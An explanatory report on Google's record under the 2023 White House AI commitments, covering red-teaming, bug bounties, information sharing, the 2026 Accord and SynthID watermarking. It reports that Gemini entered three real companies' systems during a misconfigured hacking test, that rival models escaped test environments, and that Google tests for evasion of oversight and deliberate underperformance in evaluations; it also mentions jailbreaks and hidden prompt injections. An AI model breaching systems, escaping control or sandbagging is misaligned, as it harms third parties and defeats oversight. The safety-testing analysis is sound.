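# Google and the July 2023 White House Voluntary AI Commitments

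## What Google signed in July 2023 and whether it still applies

On 21 July 2023 Google and six other companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) accepted eight voluntary commitments on artificial intelligence. The Biden administration negotiated the text and published it as *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, a short document that deals mainly with generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or video on request). The companies promised to test such systems before release, guard them against theft, label some of their output and report publicly on their weaknesses. Eight more companies joined in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability.

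The United States had no federal statute on the safety of advanced AI models in 2023, and a president cannot pass one alone. Voluntary commitments were quicker to put in place. President Biden and Vice President Harris called in the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May, and by July the companies had a text they could begin to follow at once. The administration described the commitments in July as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and in September the White House called them a "bridge to government action", with an executive order already in preparation and bipartisan legislation to follow. The expectation that binding rules would follow shaped the clause on how long the commitments last.

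### The eight commitments

The White House sorted the promises under three headings.

Safety

1. Put models through internal and external red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking or probing an AI system to find harmful behaviour or weaknesses.
2. Work toward sharing information with other companies and governments about risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards.

Security

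3. Protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, from outside attackers and from insiders. Whoever copies the weights has the model.
4. Give outsiders a reason to find and report flaws, for example through a bug bounty, a programme that pays for such reports.

Trust

5. Help users recognise AI-generated audio and visual content, through a watermark (a signal in the content that software can detect and people usually cannot notice), provenance metadata (a record attached to a file of how someone made and edited it), or both.
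6. Publish reports on what new models can do, where they fail and which uses suit them.
7. Give priority to research on societal risks, including bias, discrimination and threats to privacy.
8. Develop advanced AI to help with large social problems such as climate change and cancer.

These commitments vary widely in how specific they are and how easily outsiders can check them. The sixth is the easiest to check, because anyone can see whether a company has published a report. The White House said the report should cover the company's safety evaluations, significant limitations in performance, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. Companies may withhold findings on dangerous capabilities where publishing them would be irresponsible. The first commitment is also fairly specific. It requires red-teaming to draw on independent experts and to give significant attention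 to biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyber capabilities, a model's use of tools and control of physical systems, its capacity to copy itself, and bias. The third asks companies to restrict access to model weights to staff whose jobs require it and to run a programme for detecting insider threats, but outsiders cannot check either.

It is hard to imagine how a company could break the eighth commitment, since any large laboratory with a medical research project could say it had kept it. The second requires a company to "establish or join" a forum for shared standards. Google did so within days by co-founding the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but the commitment doesn't specify how much information companies must share through the forum.

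The watermarking promise covers only sound and pictures, not a chatbot's written answers. It also excludes the default voices of AI assistants and content that people can readily tell from reality. It applies only to systems that a company introduces after it has developed its watermarking system, so each company sets its own starting date. Google introduced its watermarking system, SynthID, in August 2023.

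The document sets no penalty for breaking a commitment, no general deadline, and names nobody to monitor compliance. The administration wrote that the companies were making the commitments "immediately", but in practice the timing depends on the release of new models, which triggers the commitments on red-teaming and reporting. Signing therefore created no new legal duty that a regulator could enforce directly. The closest legal tool is the general power of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, to act against companies that deceive the public. The agency would have to show that a company's public statements had misled consumers, which is harder than showing that a report was late.

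### Which models the promises cover

Under a scope clause, commitments that mention particular models apply only to generative models that are "overall more powerful than the current industry ...". The White House gave OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for image generation, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. The model-specific commitments therefore did not cover PaLM 2, the language model behind Google's chatbot at the time, and would cover a successor only if it was more powerful overall than the listed models, not just PaLM 2.

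The commitments on red-teaming, model weights, bug bounties, watermarking and reporting all use the words "in scope" or "within scope". These five contain the most concrete duties, but they would apply only once Google had a stronger model. The other three, on information sharing, research on societal risks and work on social problems, don't use that wording, so they applied to Google from the first day, whatever it released.

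It is unclear how to measure "overall more powerful". The clause sets no benchmark or threshold of computing power, and it names no one to judge. A model might beat GPT-4 at mathematics and lose to it at writing, and the company releasing it would decide whether it was more powerful overall. Small, cheap models raise a related problem, because a company can release one to a very large public while it remains weaker than GPT-4. For sound and video, the clause gives no example to compare against. The word "current" could mean a frontier that moves with each release, but the named models tie it to July 2023, and on that reading the standard has become easier to meet every year. By late 2026, any flagship model from a leading laboratory far exceeds it.

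For the companies that joined in September 2023, the threshold appears to have been each company's own most advanced model instead of the industry's. That would make sense for firms such as Adobe and Salesforce, which might never have released a model stronger overall than GPT-4 and so might never have had any obligations under the July threshold. The change did not affect Google, which had signed the July text.

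### What Google announced

Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, used a blog post, *Our commitment to advancing bold and responsible AI, together*, to announce the company's part in the commitments. Most of the post describes work that bears on the commitments but that Google was already doing before 21 July. Walker pointed to flood forecasting and breast-cancer screening, the AI Principles that the company had published in 2018 and the team that reviewed new systems against them, a recent framework for securing AI systems, and a bug-bounty programme that Google had already expanded to cover AI. He also wrote that Google put its models through adversarial testing.

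In the short forward-looking part, Google said it would take part in more red-teaming exercises, including one the following month at DEF CON, a hacker conference. That exercise was the only item with a date. Google also said it would "soon" build watermarking, metadata and other techniques into its latest generative models, and would add a tool to Google Search showing where an image first appeared online. It would share "regular progress reports on our work" and keep exchanging information and best practices with other companies.

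Walker did not mention testing for biological risk, protecting model weights, or reporting on each significant new model. The omissions do not release Google from anything, because he also wrote that the company was "endorsing these commitments", which covers the whole White House text. They show which promises Google chose to present to its own readers. The difference between a progress report and a report on each model matters most. A company can publish an accurate progress report on its policies and research every year without ever saying how a particular model did in its safety tests. The White House text calls for reports on individual models, and the difference came up again in 2025 in the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro.

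### How long the promises last

The White House text has one sentence on duration, which states that the companies "intend" to keep their promises until binding rules on "substantially the same issues" apply. It sets no expiry date or procedure for withdrawing, and no one is responsible for deciding whether a regulation is close enough to count. "Intend" is also a weak verb, and a company that changed its mind would be going back on its word but would not be in breach of contract.

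Three sets of rules might have ended the pledge. The first is the executive order on AI that President Biden signed in October 2023. It required developers of the most powerful models to tell the federal government about their safety tests and how they protected their weights, which overlaps with the first and third commitments. But it did not require the public reports promised in the sixth commitment, and it did not oblige Google to run a bug bounty. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Trump's order of 2 June 2026 set up a review of frontier models before release, but companies enter it voluntarily, so it hardly counts as a regulation in the sense of the clause.

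The European Union's AI Act is a better candidate, because it is binding law and Google sells its models in Europe. Since August 2025 the Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate and adversarially test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. It also has rules on marking AI-generated content, so it covers much of the 2023 list. However, much of the documentation goes to regulators and businesses that build on the models rather than the public, and the Act has no counterpart to the promises on societal research or on using AI against disease and climate change. The clause does not say whose regulations it means, but the White House wrote it as part of an American programme of executive action and legislation, so it would be odd if a European law had released Google from its commitments.

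California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, including how they secure unreleased weights, and to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, and they face civil penalties for violations. The law is probably the closest thing in the United States to a legal replacement for the reporting commitment. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, argued that California's choices in implementing the law would matter for AI governance well beyond the state. But SB 53 concentrates on catastrophic risk. It does not require watermarks or bug bounties, and it largely leaves bias and privacy to other laws.

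Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that, as of September 2026, Congress was at an impasse over AI legislation and Trump opposed a federal law.

The better reading is that the July 2023 commitments still apply on their own terms, because the clause treats them as a group and no regulation in force covers them all. Google could argue instead that each promise lapses once a law covers its subject. The promises on red-teaming, weight security and model reports would lapse first, though Google would then have much the same duties by law, at least in Europe and California. Google does not appear to have made that argument, or to have declared the pledge ended or replaced. OpenAI, another July signatory, has since written in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that frontier developers "have already adopted White House voluntary commitments".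 That is weak evidence about the 2023 text, because by the autumn of 2026 the phrase could also refer to a second set of White House promises.

### The 2026 Accord

Google signed that second set, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, signed alongside President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. "Super intelligence" here is Trump's preferred term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed in July 2023, did not sign this time. The accord followed a series of incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got out of their test environments.

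*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that the Accord asks of each company. The first is a set of internal controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of the company's models (roughly, whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and deployment. These controls must address cyber, biological and chemical risks and keep models from hacking into other systems. Second, an internal team should check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems the team finds. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator should make its own assessment. Fourth, an independent committee of the board of directors should receive reports from the internal team and the outside evaluator and see that the company acts on them.

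The Accord is as voluntary as the 2023 text. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball noted that the White House had announced no enforcement mechanism. The signatories acknowledged that over time it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was among those who doubted that self-policing deserved so much faith. It also noted that the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form or had promised them before.

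Unlike the 2023 commitments, the Accord has deadlines and a government body following up on it. On 3 December 2026 the administration's AI task force, under Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, met the six companies. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies only "will aim" to have the board committee meet by that same January date to review compliance, in the White House's words as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

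The Accord's text probably does not mention the 2023 commitments, since detailed press accounts of it, including the long paraphrase that webindia123 carried, do not mention them. The Accord does not replace them in substance either. Its outside audits and board oversight go further than anything Google promised in 2023, when outsiders were to help with red-teaming and report flaws. But the press accounts describe no duty to watermark content, pay for bug reports or publish an evaluation of each new model. The auditors report their findings to a committee of Google's board, whereas Google promised in its sixth 2023 commitment to give test results to the public.

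## Red-teaming, bug bounties and information sharing

### Five areas to test

The White House explained its concerns about two of the five risk areas in the first commitment. A model could make it easier for someone to design, obtain or use a biological, chemical or radiological weapon. It could also help people find and exploit software flaws, although the White House acknowledged that the same capabilities can help defenders and may be appropriate to include in a product. The other three areas are tool use, self-replication and societal risks such as bias.

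Companies must disclose their red-teaming procedures in their public reports. They must also draw on independent experts for every major public release of an in-scope model, but the commitments set no minimum number of experts, no test of their independence, and no rule on how much access they get or for how long. A company could arguably comply by giving one outside chemist an afternoon with a finished product.

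### What Google did in 2023

Google's *Fulfilling the Voluntary Industry Commitments on AI*, a self-assessment from later in 2023, lists several exercises under this heading. The best known is a public exercise at DEF CON in August 2023, which the White House sponsored. Participants had 50 minutes at a laptop to make chatbots from eight developers misbehave, without knowing whose model they were attacking, and scored points for each challenge they completed. Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that helped run the event, counted 2,244 participants and more than 17,000 conversations on 21 topics, including cybersecurity, misinformation and human rights. It reported on the models together and did not rank the companies, so the results show little about Google's model.

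A crowd of that size is good at finding many ways a chatbot can give false, biased or indiscreet answers. It is much less suited to testing for the weapons risks on the White House list, because specialists would need weeks to assess whether a model would help a trained biologist make a pathogen. The commitments also had little to do with bringing about the exercise, which the White House had announced in May 2023, more than two months before Google signed.

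Google ran two smaller events of its own. It invited 30 expert bug hunters to a hackathon alongside DEF CON, where they tested its public AI products in more technical depth. At an internal "Hack-AI-thon", hundreds of specialists in security, trust and safety, and responsible AI held over 2,600 safety-focused conversations with a model. Google wrote that these conversations helped it improve the technology, but did not say what they uncovered.

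The self-assessment also credits Google with setting up a dedicated AI Red Team to look at security, abuse, bias and other societal risks. The team existed before the pledge, since Google Cloud (2023) mentioned its first published report in a newsletter dated 20 July, the day before the signing.

Google's 2023 list therefore covers security and societal risk reasonably well, but includes no tests for biological weapons, chemical weapons or self-replication. A year after the signing, Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, criticized the whole industry in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. He said that even where companies claimed comprehensive red-teaming, outsiders did not know the results or "exactly what they are testing for".

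### What Google tests now

Fergusson's complaint has less force today, at least for the most dangerous capabilities. In May 2024 the company issued the first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, a set of rules for identifying when a model reaches a "critical capability level", at which it may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the developer adds protections. According to an outside summary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, Google was the third frontier company to adopt such a framework and has revised it three times, most recently on 17 April 2026. The table compares the five areas with the risk headings in the framework's first and current versions.

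| Area in the 2023 commitment | Version 1.0 (May 2024) | Version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Biological, chemical, radiological | Biosecurity | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear |
| Cyber capabilities | Cybersecurity | Cyber |
| Tool use and physical control | No heading | No heading |
| Self-replication | Autonomy | No separate heading; nearest is machine-learning research and misalignment |
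| Bias and other societal risks | No heading | No heading; harmful manipulation is related |

The framework clearly covers weapons and cyber, but its coverage of self-replication is less clear. Google DeepMind had published self-replication tests on early Gemini models in 2024, and these fit under autonomy in the first version of the framework. The current version instead tracks "stealth and situational awareness", which is roughly whether a model could evade oversight and understands its own circumstances. A model with those abilities would be more worrying if it could also copy itself, but self-replication is a separate ability that needs its own tests. Tool use has no separate heading, but the cyber work involves it because a model has to use tools to attack a practice network. Bias falls outside the framework, which is built around severe harm. Google has handled bias through product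 policies and fairness evaluations, which its 2023 self-assessment also described.

Google has explained its reasoning in the two areas it covers best, cyber and weapons. In its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind wrote that its cyber work assesses how far a model could cut the cost of high-impact attacks. For weapons, it estimates how much additional harm a given kind of attacker could do with the model's help. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, follows the same approach at greater length. Its weapons chapter begins with threat modelling, compares the model with the critical capability levels, and adds further tests, some by independent outsiders. It then considers whether the model detected that it was being evaluated and deliberately underperformed, which would make the earlier results unreliable.

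Google named several outside testers when it launched Gemini 3: the UK government's AI Security Institute and the private evaluators Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode. Irregular, a security firm, has run hacking tests on Gemini, and the US government joined the testers in 2026. These groups fit the description "independent domain experts" much better than the crowd at DEF CON, but Google still chooses most of its testers and decides what they see.

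The cyber tests have also become more important as the models have improved. On 28 October 2026 Google announced a newer model than Argon. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) calls the new model the company's strongest and advertises its "state-of-the-art cybersecurity" abilities. The 2023 text permits Google to sell such abilities, but the company promised to test them before release.

### The bug bounty

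Google was paying outside researchers to report flaws in its products long before 2023, and by its own count gave them over $12 million in 2022. It extended the scheme to generative AI in October 2023. Google argued in *Acting on our commitment to safe and secure AI* that generative AI raises problems that ordinary security work does not, such as unfair bias, manipulation of the model and hallucinations (confident false statements), and that outsiders could help find new vulnerabilities.

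Two months later Crisp and Keller (2023), writing for Google, described the expansion as "part of our effort to implement the voluntary AI commitments". Companies seldom attribute a specific change to a voluntary pledge so directly, so the statement deserves some weight. But Walker's post in July had already described the bounty programme as covering AI. The pledge most likely shaped, and perhaps sped up, an expansion that was already under way.

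Google's bug bounty has drawn criticism for what it excludes. In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assessed laboratories' safety work for the website AI Lab Watch, told Transformer that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. For example, the bounties run by Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, and did not pay people for showing that a model would help with misuse. Stein-Perlman said the wording was so vague that a bounty with many such exclusions "arguably complies with the commitment".

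The commitment lets companies either set up bounties, contests or prizes for reporting weaknesses "such as unsafe behaviors" or "include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs". Google chose the second option, which does not require it to pay for reports of unsafe behaviour. Its exclusion of jailbreaks therefore complies with the wording but misses much of the commitment's purpose, because the rest of the White House text is about weaknesses like a jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to make a weapon.

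Google defended the exclusion when it relaunched the scheme in October 2025. Briefly's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* quotes the company as doubting that a reward programme is "the right format for addressing content-related issues". Google said the programme was mainly for researchers to report security vulnerabilities and abuse directly to the company. Google asks people to report bad output through its products' feedback tools.

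This argument is a better reason to exclude trivial jailbreaks than to exclude all of them. An engineer can usually fix a security hole and check that it has gone, whereas a jailbreak may work only some of the time and reappear in different words, and the remedy is often to retrain the model. A reward panel could also receive too many trivial reports, such as screenshots of rude chatbots. But a narrow bounty is quite manageable. Anthropic and OpenAI have both run bounties for "universal" jailbreaks, single methods that defeat a model's safeguards across a whole set of dangerous questions.

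The current scheme is the AI Vulnerability Reward Program. Google had previously handled AI reports within its programme for product abuse, and Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* presents the move as a way to make the scope and the payments clearer. Rewards depend on the kind of harm and the importance of the product. SecurityWeek reported these maximum payments:

- $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product, and $15,000 in a standard one.
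- $15,000 for extracting sensitive data from a flagship or standard product, and $10,000 in the lowest tier.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reports that bonuses can raise a single payment to $30,000 and that total payments for AI flaws had passed $430,000 by October 2025. That is far less than the $12 million Google paid for all products in 2022 alone, though the AI scheme was new and much narrower.

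The bounty's scope has stayed narrow. *Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP)*, presented at DEF CON in 2026 by Google employees Kotheimer and Di Bartolo, described a focus on security vulnerabilities and "specific abuse risks". Its examples were data theft and unauthorised actions that follow when an AI product reads hostile instructions hidden in, say, an email or a web page. These are serious problems for Google's users, but the bounty does little for the people someone might harm with the help of a jailbroken model, most of whom are not Google's users.

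### Sharing with other companies

Google shares information with other companies mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members as of June 2026 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to testimony by its director, Meserole (2026).

Formal sharing did not begin until 20 months after the Forum's founding. In March 2025, Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reported that every member had signed. Under the agreement, only member firms receive the information, which covers weaknesses in models, such as new jailbreaks; threats from people trying to steal or tamper with models; and worrying capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks or at acting without supervision. The agreement concentrates on risks to national security and public safety, so a finding about racial bias, for example, would fall outside it.

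The delay was partly legal, because rival companies that exchange confidential information can breach competition law. They also want to protect their trade secrets. The Forum spent about a year working with its members' lawyers on protections. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* announced that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the arrangement to develop guidance and test data on biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve legitimate or harmful ends. The Forum planned to try sharing with non-member developers.

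There is no public breakdown by company, so Google's contribution could be large or close to nothing. The full agreement is not public either, as a commenter pointed out in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, so it is hard to know whether a member that withholds a discovery faces any consequences. Some secrecy is unavoidable because a public library of working jailbreaks would help attackers, but publishing aggregate figures would not carry that risk.

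### Sharing with governments and the public

On 5 May 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had made theirs in August 2024, so Google's came 21 months later and nearly three years after the White House pledge. The delay did not break the 2023 commitments, which call for close engagement with governments but not for a testing agreement. The UK's institute had tested Gemini in the meantime.

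According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements let government evaluators test models before and after release, including in classified settings. Developers often provide versions with reduced or no safeguards, so evaluators can test capabilities that safeguards would normally block. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by the time of the announcement but did not say how many involved Google. The announcement includes no duty to publish results and describes any resulting product changes as voluntary.

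The arrangement has since become more political. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that its staff were answering informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. In August, Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026) covered a separate voluntary federal framework for testing models' hacking abilities. The framework was still unpublished the following month, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared.

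The public channel consists mainly of model cards and safety reports, and Google's record on these is uneven. When Gemini 2.5 Pro came out in 2025 without a model card, a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) on 2 April that one was "forthcoming". A week later Google had still not published it. The long report on Argon is a clear improvement.

### The Gemini test incident of 2026

In May 2026 Irregular ran a hacking test in which Gemini was supposed to break into a fictional company. The test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet, and the fictional company shared its name with a real one. Gemini entered the systems of three real companies. According to Google, Gemini stopped in each case once it recognised that the target was real. Kerns (2026) reported in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that Gemini took no information.

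Google learned of this from Irregular. The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026), a Reuters story, cites an Irregular spokesperson as saying that all the relevant laboratories were notified in late July, about two months or more after the event. Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, said Google had made sure the three companies knew, but gave no date. The public found out on 18 September, about seven weeks after Google did, and only because The Wall Street Journal broke the story, which Google then confirmed. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* added that Google had not named the companies or the version of Gemini. Adkins's published remarks do not mention a report to CAISI, with which Google had signed its agreement that spring.

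Google said the hacks did not require public disclosure because, in Adkins's words, "the model acted appropriately". The model does seem to have behaved better than some of its rivals' models in similar incidents, and the original mistake was human. But a model's good behaviour does not settle whether the public should hear about an incident. An AI system entered three companies' networks without permission because of a fault in a testing arrangement that several laboratories shared. Sabin reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) that the laboratories and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed their own cases by the end of August, when Google already knew about its own.

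None of this clearly violates the second commitment, which only asks companies to "work toward" sharing information and sets no deadline. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement does not obviously fill the gap either. In a May 2026 brief, the Forum distinguished its own information sharing from incident reporting, in which a company notifies an authority within a fixed period after something goes wrong. Google promised information sharing in 2023 but not incident reporting, which would have set a deadline for telling anyone what happened in May.

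## Watermarking AI-generated images, audio and video

The fifth commitment aims to let people find out whether a picture or recording came from an AI system. The White House text contains four tests for a company:

1. Put a robust watermark, a provenance record or both on audio and visual content from its public, in-scope systems.
2. Include in the watermark or record an identifier of the service or model that created the content. It need not identify the user.
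3. Provide a tool or an API (an interface that other software can call) for checking whether a piece of content came from the company's system.
4. Work with other companies and standards bodies on a shared technical framework for telling AI-generated content from content made by users.

Google also marks some generated text, though the commitment does not cover text. According to Google DeepMind, SynthID can slightly change a language model's odds of choosing each possible next word, leaving a pattern that software can detect in as few as three sentences.

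The White House did not define "robust" or say that the checking tool had to be open to the public. Google could therefore pass a literal reading of the third test with a tool that only selected testers could use.

### How SynthID marks an image

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's technical paper on the image version, describes one neural network that adds the watermark (the encoder) and another that looks for it (the decoder). The process has five steps.

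1. A generative model finishes an image.
2. The encoder changes the pixels very slightly. The changes depend on the picture itself, which makes it harder to copy a watermark from one image to another.
3. The encoder can also write a payload, a short string of bits that can distinguish one model or customer from another. The version for partner companies holds 136 bits.
4. Later, the decoder receives a suspect file, without the original image or the prompt, and computes a score for the presence of a watermark.
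5. The system compares the score with a threshold and returns a verdict, or abstains.

Because the encoder works on finished images, Google can use it with any generator, including future ones. The drawback is that the encoder has to alter every picture it marks.

The engineers train the decoder on marked and unmarked images after random edits such as crops and compression. They look for an encoder f and a decoder g such that, for an image x and a random edit t, g(t(f(x))) comes out as "marked" and g(t(x)) as "unmarked" as often as possible, provided that d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε. The function d measures the visible difference between the original and the marked copy, and ε is the largest difference the engineers will tolerate. A larger ε allows a watermark that survives more editing but is easier to notice, and a longer payload makes the problem harder. In side-by-side comparisons, the team aimed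 for colleagues to pick out the marked copy about half the time, which is no better than guessing.

To decide whether a file is watermarked, Gowal and colleagues favour comparing its score with the scores of images known to be unmarked. If m of n such images score at least as high as the file, then p = (m + 1) / (n + 1). A small p means that an unmarked image would rarely score so high. For example, with 9,999 comparison images and a limit of 0.1% on p, the system would report a watermark only if nine or fewer images scored at least as high as the file. A second comparison, with marked images, controls the rate of missed watermarks, and the system can abstain when the evidence is unclear.

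The original detector showed users some of this uncertainty. Popular Science's *Google made an invisible watermark for AI-generated images* described three confidence levels, including a middle one for results that users should treat with caution. Google's current public portal has only two verdicts, "detected" and "not detected", so an unclear case now looks the same as content without a watermark.

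### Audio and video

SynthID puts its signal into the frequency components of a sound recording. According to *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026), it marks video frame by frame and treats the soundtrack separately. Google can do much of this marking while the model is still generating the clip, but it can mark an image only after the image is finished.

The result is also more detailed, because a clip can be partly synthetic. When Google added video checks to its Gemini app in December 2025, the app reported on audio and visuals separately and identified which segments contained the watermark. For real footage with an AI-generated voiceover, it might report a watermark in ten seconds of the audio and none in the visuals.

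### C2PA metadata

Unlike a watermark, provenance metadata is a record attached to the file. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Google and Adobe, maintains the main standard, and users see these records under the name "Content Credentials". The camera or AI tool that creates a file attaches a cryptographically signed record of how it was made. Editing programs that support the standard can add their own signed entries. Software can then check the signatures, and a mismatch shows that someone has changed the file or the record without signing for the change.

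Unlike watermarks on AI output, these records can also be used to identify real photographs. InfoQ (2026) reported that Google was extending them to the camera app on its Pixel 8, 9 and 10 phones to certify that photos and videos did not come from AI.

The C2PA record sits alongside the picture in the file, so it is easy to lose. A screenshot creates a new file without it, and re-saving can discard it. Gowal and colleagues note that software often strips metadata by accident and that removing it on purpose is trivial. The Council on Foreign Relations concluded that C2PA does not solve the problem of detecting synthetic images, since people who want to deceive can delete the record. A watermark in the pixels can survive a screenshot, but it holds much less information (136 bits is enough for 17 characters of plain text). It makes sense to use both, as Google now does.

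### The rollout against the four tests

*Marking content.* Google DeepMind launched SynthID in beta on 29 August 2023, 39 days after the White House signing, to watermark images from Google's generator Imagen (Google DeepMind, 2023). Google had said in May that it was building watermarking into its models, so the work began before the pledge. The beta passed the first test only for Imagen's images and did not cover audio or video. Google added AI-generated music in November 2023. By May 2025, according to Google's *SynthID Detector*, the system covered content from Gemini, Imagen, the music model Lyria and the video model Veo, enough to pass the first test in all three media.

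Google's watermarking has some gaps. When Google Photos began marking pictures altered with its Reimagine tool, Google warned in *We're bringing SynthID to Reimagine in Magic Editor* (2025) that some edits, such as recolouring a small flower, may be too small to mark. Gowal and colleagues wrote that SynthID was marking all of Google's AI-generated imagery, but also that a developer can choose to skip nearly uniform images. Bonk (2026) reported in *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content* that Google began letting users remove the visible label in August 2026. The invisible watermark stays, so Google still complies, but people who would never think to check for it may no longer learn that the content is AI-generated.

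Google's published totals have risen quickly:

- over 10 billion pieces of content by May 2025
- over 20 billion by November 2025, according to Google's *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*
- over 100 billion images and videos, plus 60,000 years of audio, by May 2026, as Tarre (2026), in *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome*, reported
- over 180 billion items by October 2026, a total that gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026) attributes to partner companies' products as well as Google's own.

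The totals are hard to compare because the technical paper counts video frames, and a minute of video has more than a thousand. They also don't show what share of its output Google marks, which is the subject of the first test.

The payload has room for a model identifier, and Gowal and colleagues say that serving several models and partners is one of its purposes. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* that a positive verdict in the public portal means only that some AI model using SynthID probably made or edited the file. Google may well meet the commitment's identifier requirement, since the identifier has to be in the data and not on the user's screen, but outsiders cannot confirm this from the portal's verdict.

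Providing a detection tool was the slowest part. In May 2025 Google launched its detector portal for journalists, media professionals and researchers, with a waiting list. By then, "About this image" was showing the public whether some pictures had the watermark. People could not check an image by uploading it to the Gemini app until November 2025, 27 months after the beta. Checks in Search and Chrome followed in 2026, and in early October *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) announced that the portal was open to everyone. The earlier tools arguably passed the third test as written, but they did little for the commitment's stated purpose of helping users understand what they are looking at. The open portal does much more, although users must sign in and stay within daily limits, and Google bans bulk checks by software, so a newsroom cannot use it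 to screen thousands of pictures automatically.

*Shared standards.* Google joined the Partnership on AI's framework for synthetic media in 2023 and supports C2PA. Its strongest claim is that OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao have since adopted SynthID. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* lists Apple as coming soon. But a shared watermark is of limited use without shared detection. In mid-2026 people still had to use OpenAI's own detector to check images made with ChatGPT. The EBU, the association of European public broadcasters, noted that this detector could not check video. Google's portal now recognises all four companies' watermarks, which is real progress on the fourth test, though many image generators remain outside the system.

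### How well the watermark and the detector hold up

The most detailed figures on robustness come from Google. Gowal and colleagues marked 10,000 photographs with the partner version of SynthID and applied 30 common edits, including rotation, compression, filters and added text. They set the detector to falsely flag 0.1% of unmarked images, averaged across the harshest edits. It found 99.98% of the watermarks when the strength of the edits varied at random and 99.72% when every edit was at its harshest. The next-best method found 83.37% under the harsh settings. SynthID's detection rate was lowest, at 98.06%, for combinations of several harsh edits.

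These results are excellent for ordinary handling, but they are much weaker evidence of how the watermark would withstand a determined attacker. According to the paper, perfect security is impossible, and the aim is to make attacks difficult and expensive. The results are also for the partner version. As Rijo noted, Google publishes no accuracy rates for the portal.

AI edits are harder for a watermark to survive than rotation or filters, because they can redraw much of a picture. *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing* (2026) tested eight research watermarks against five AI editors, with detectors set to a false-alarm rate of about 1%. Seven remained detectable in at least 98.6% of edited images. The eighth, Tree-Ring, was detectable in only 63% to 80%, depending on the editor. Further distortions after the edit widened that gap, and three more methods fell behind the leaders. The benchmark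 is only indirect evidence about SynthID, but it suggests that a good watermark can survive an AI edit and that later distortions also affect detection.

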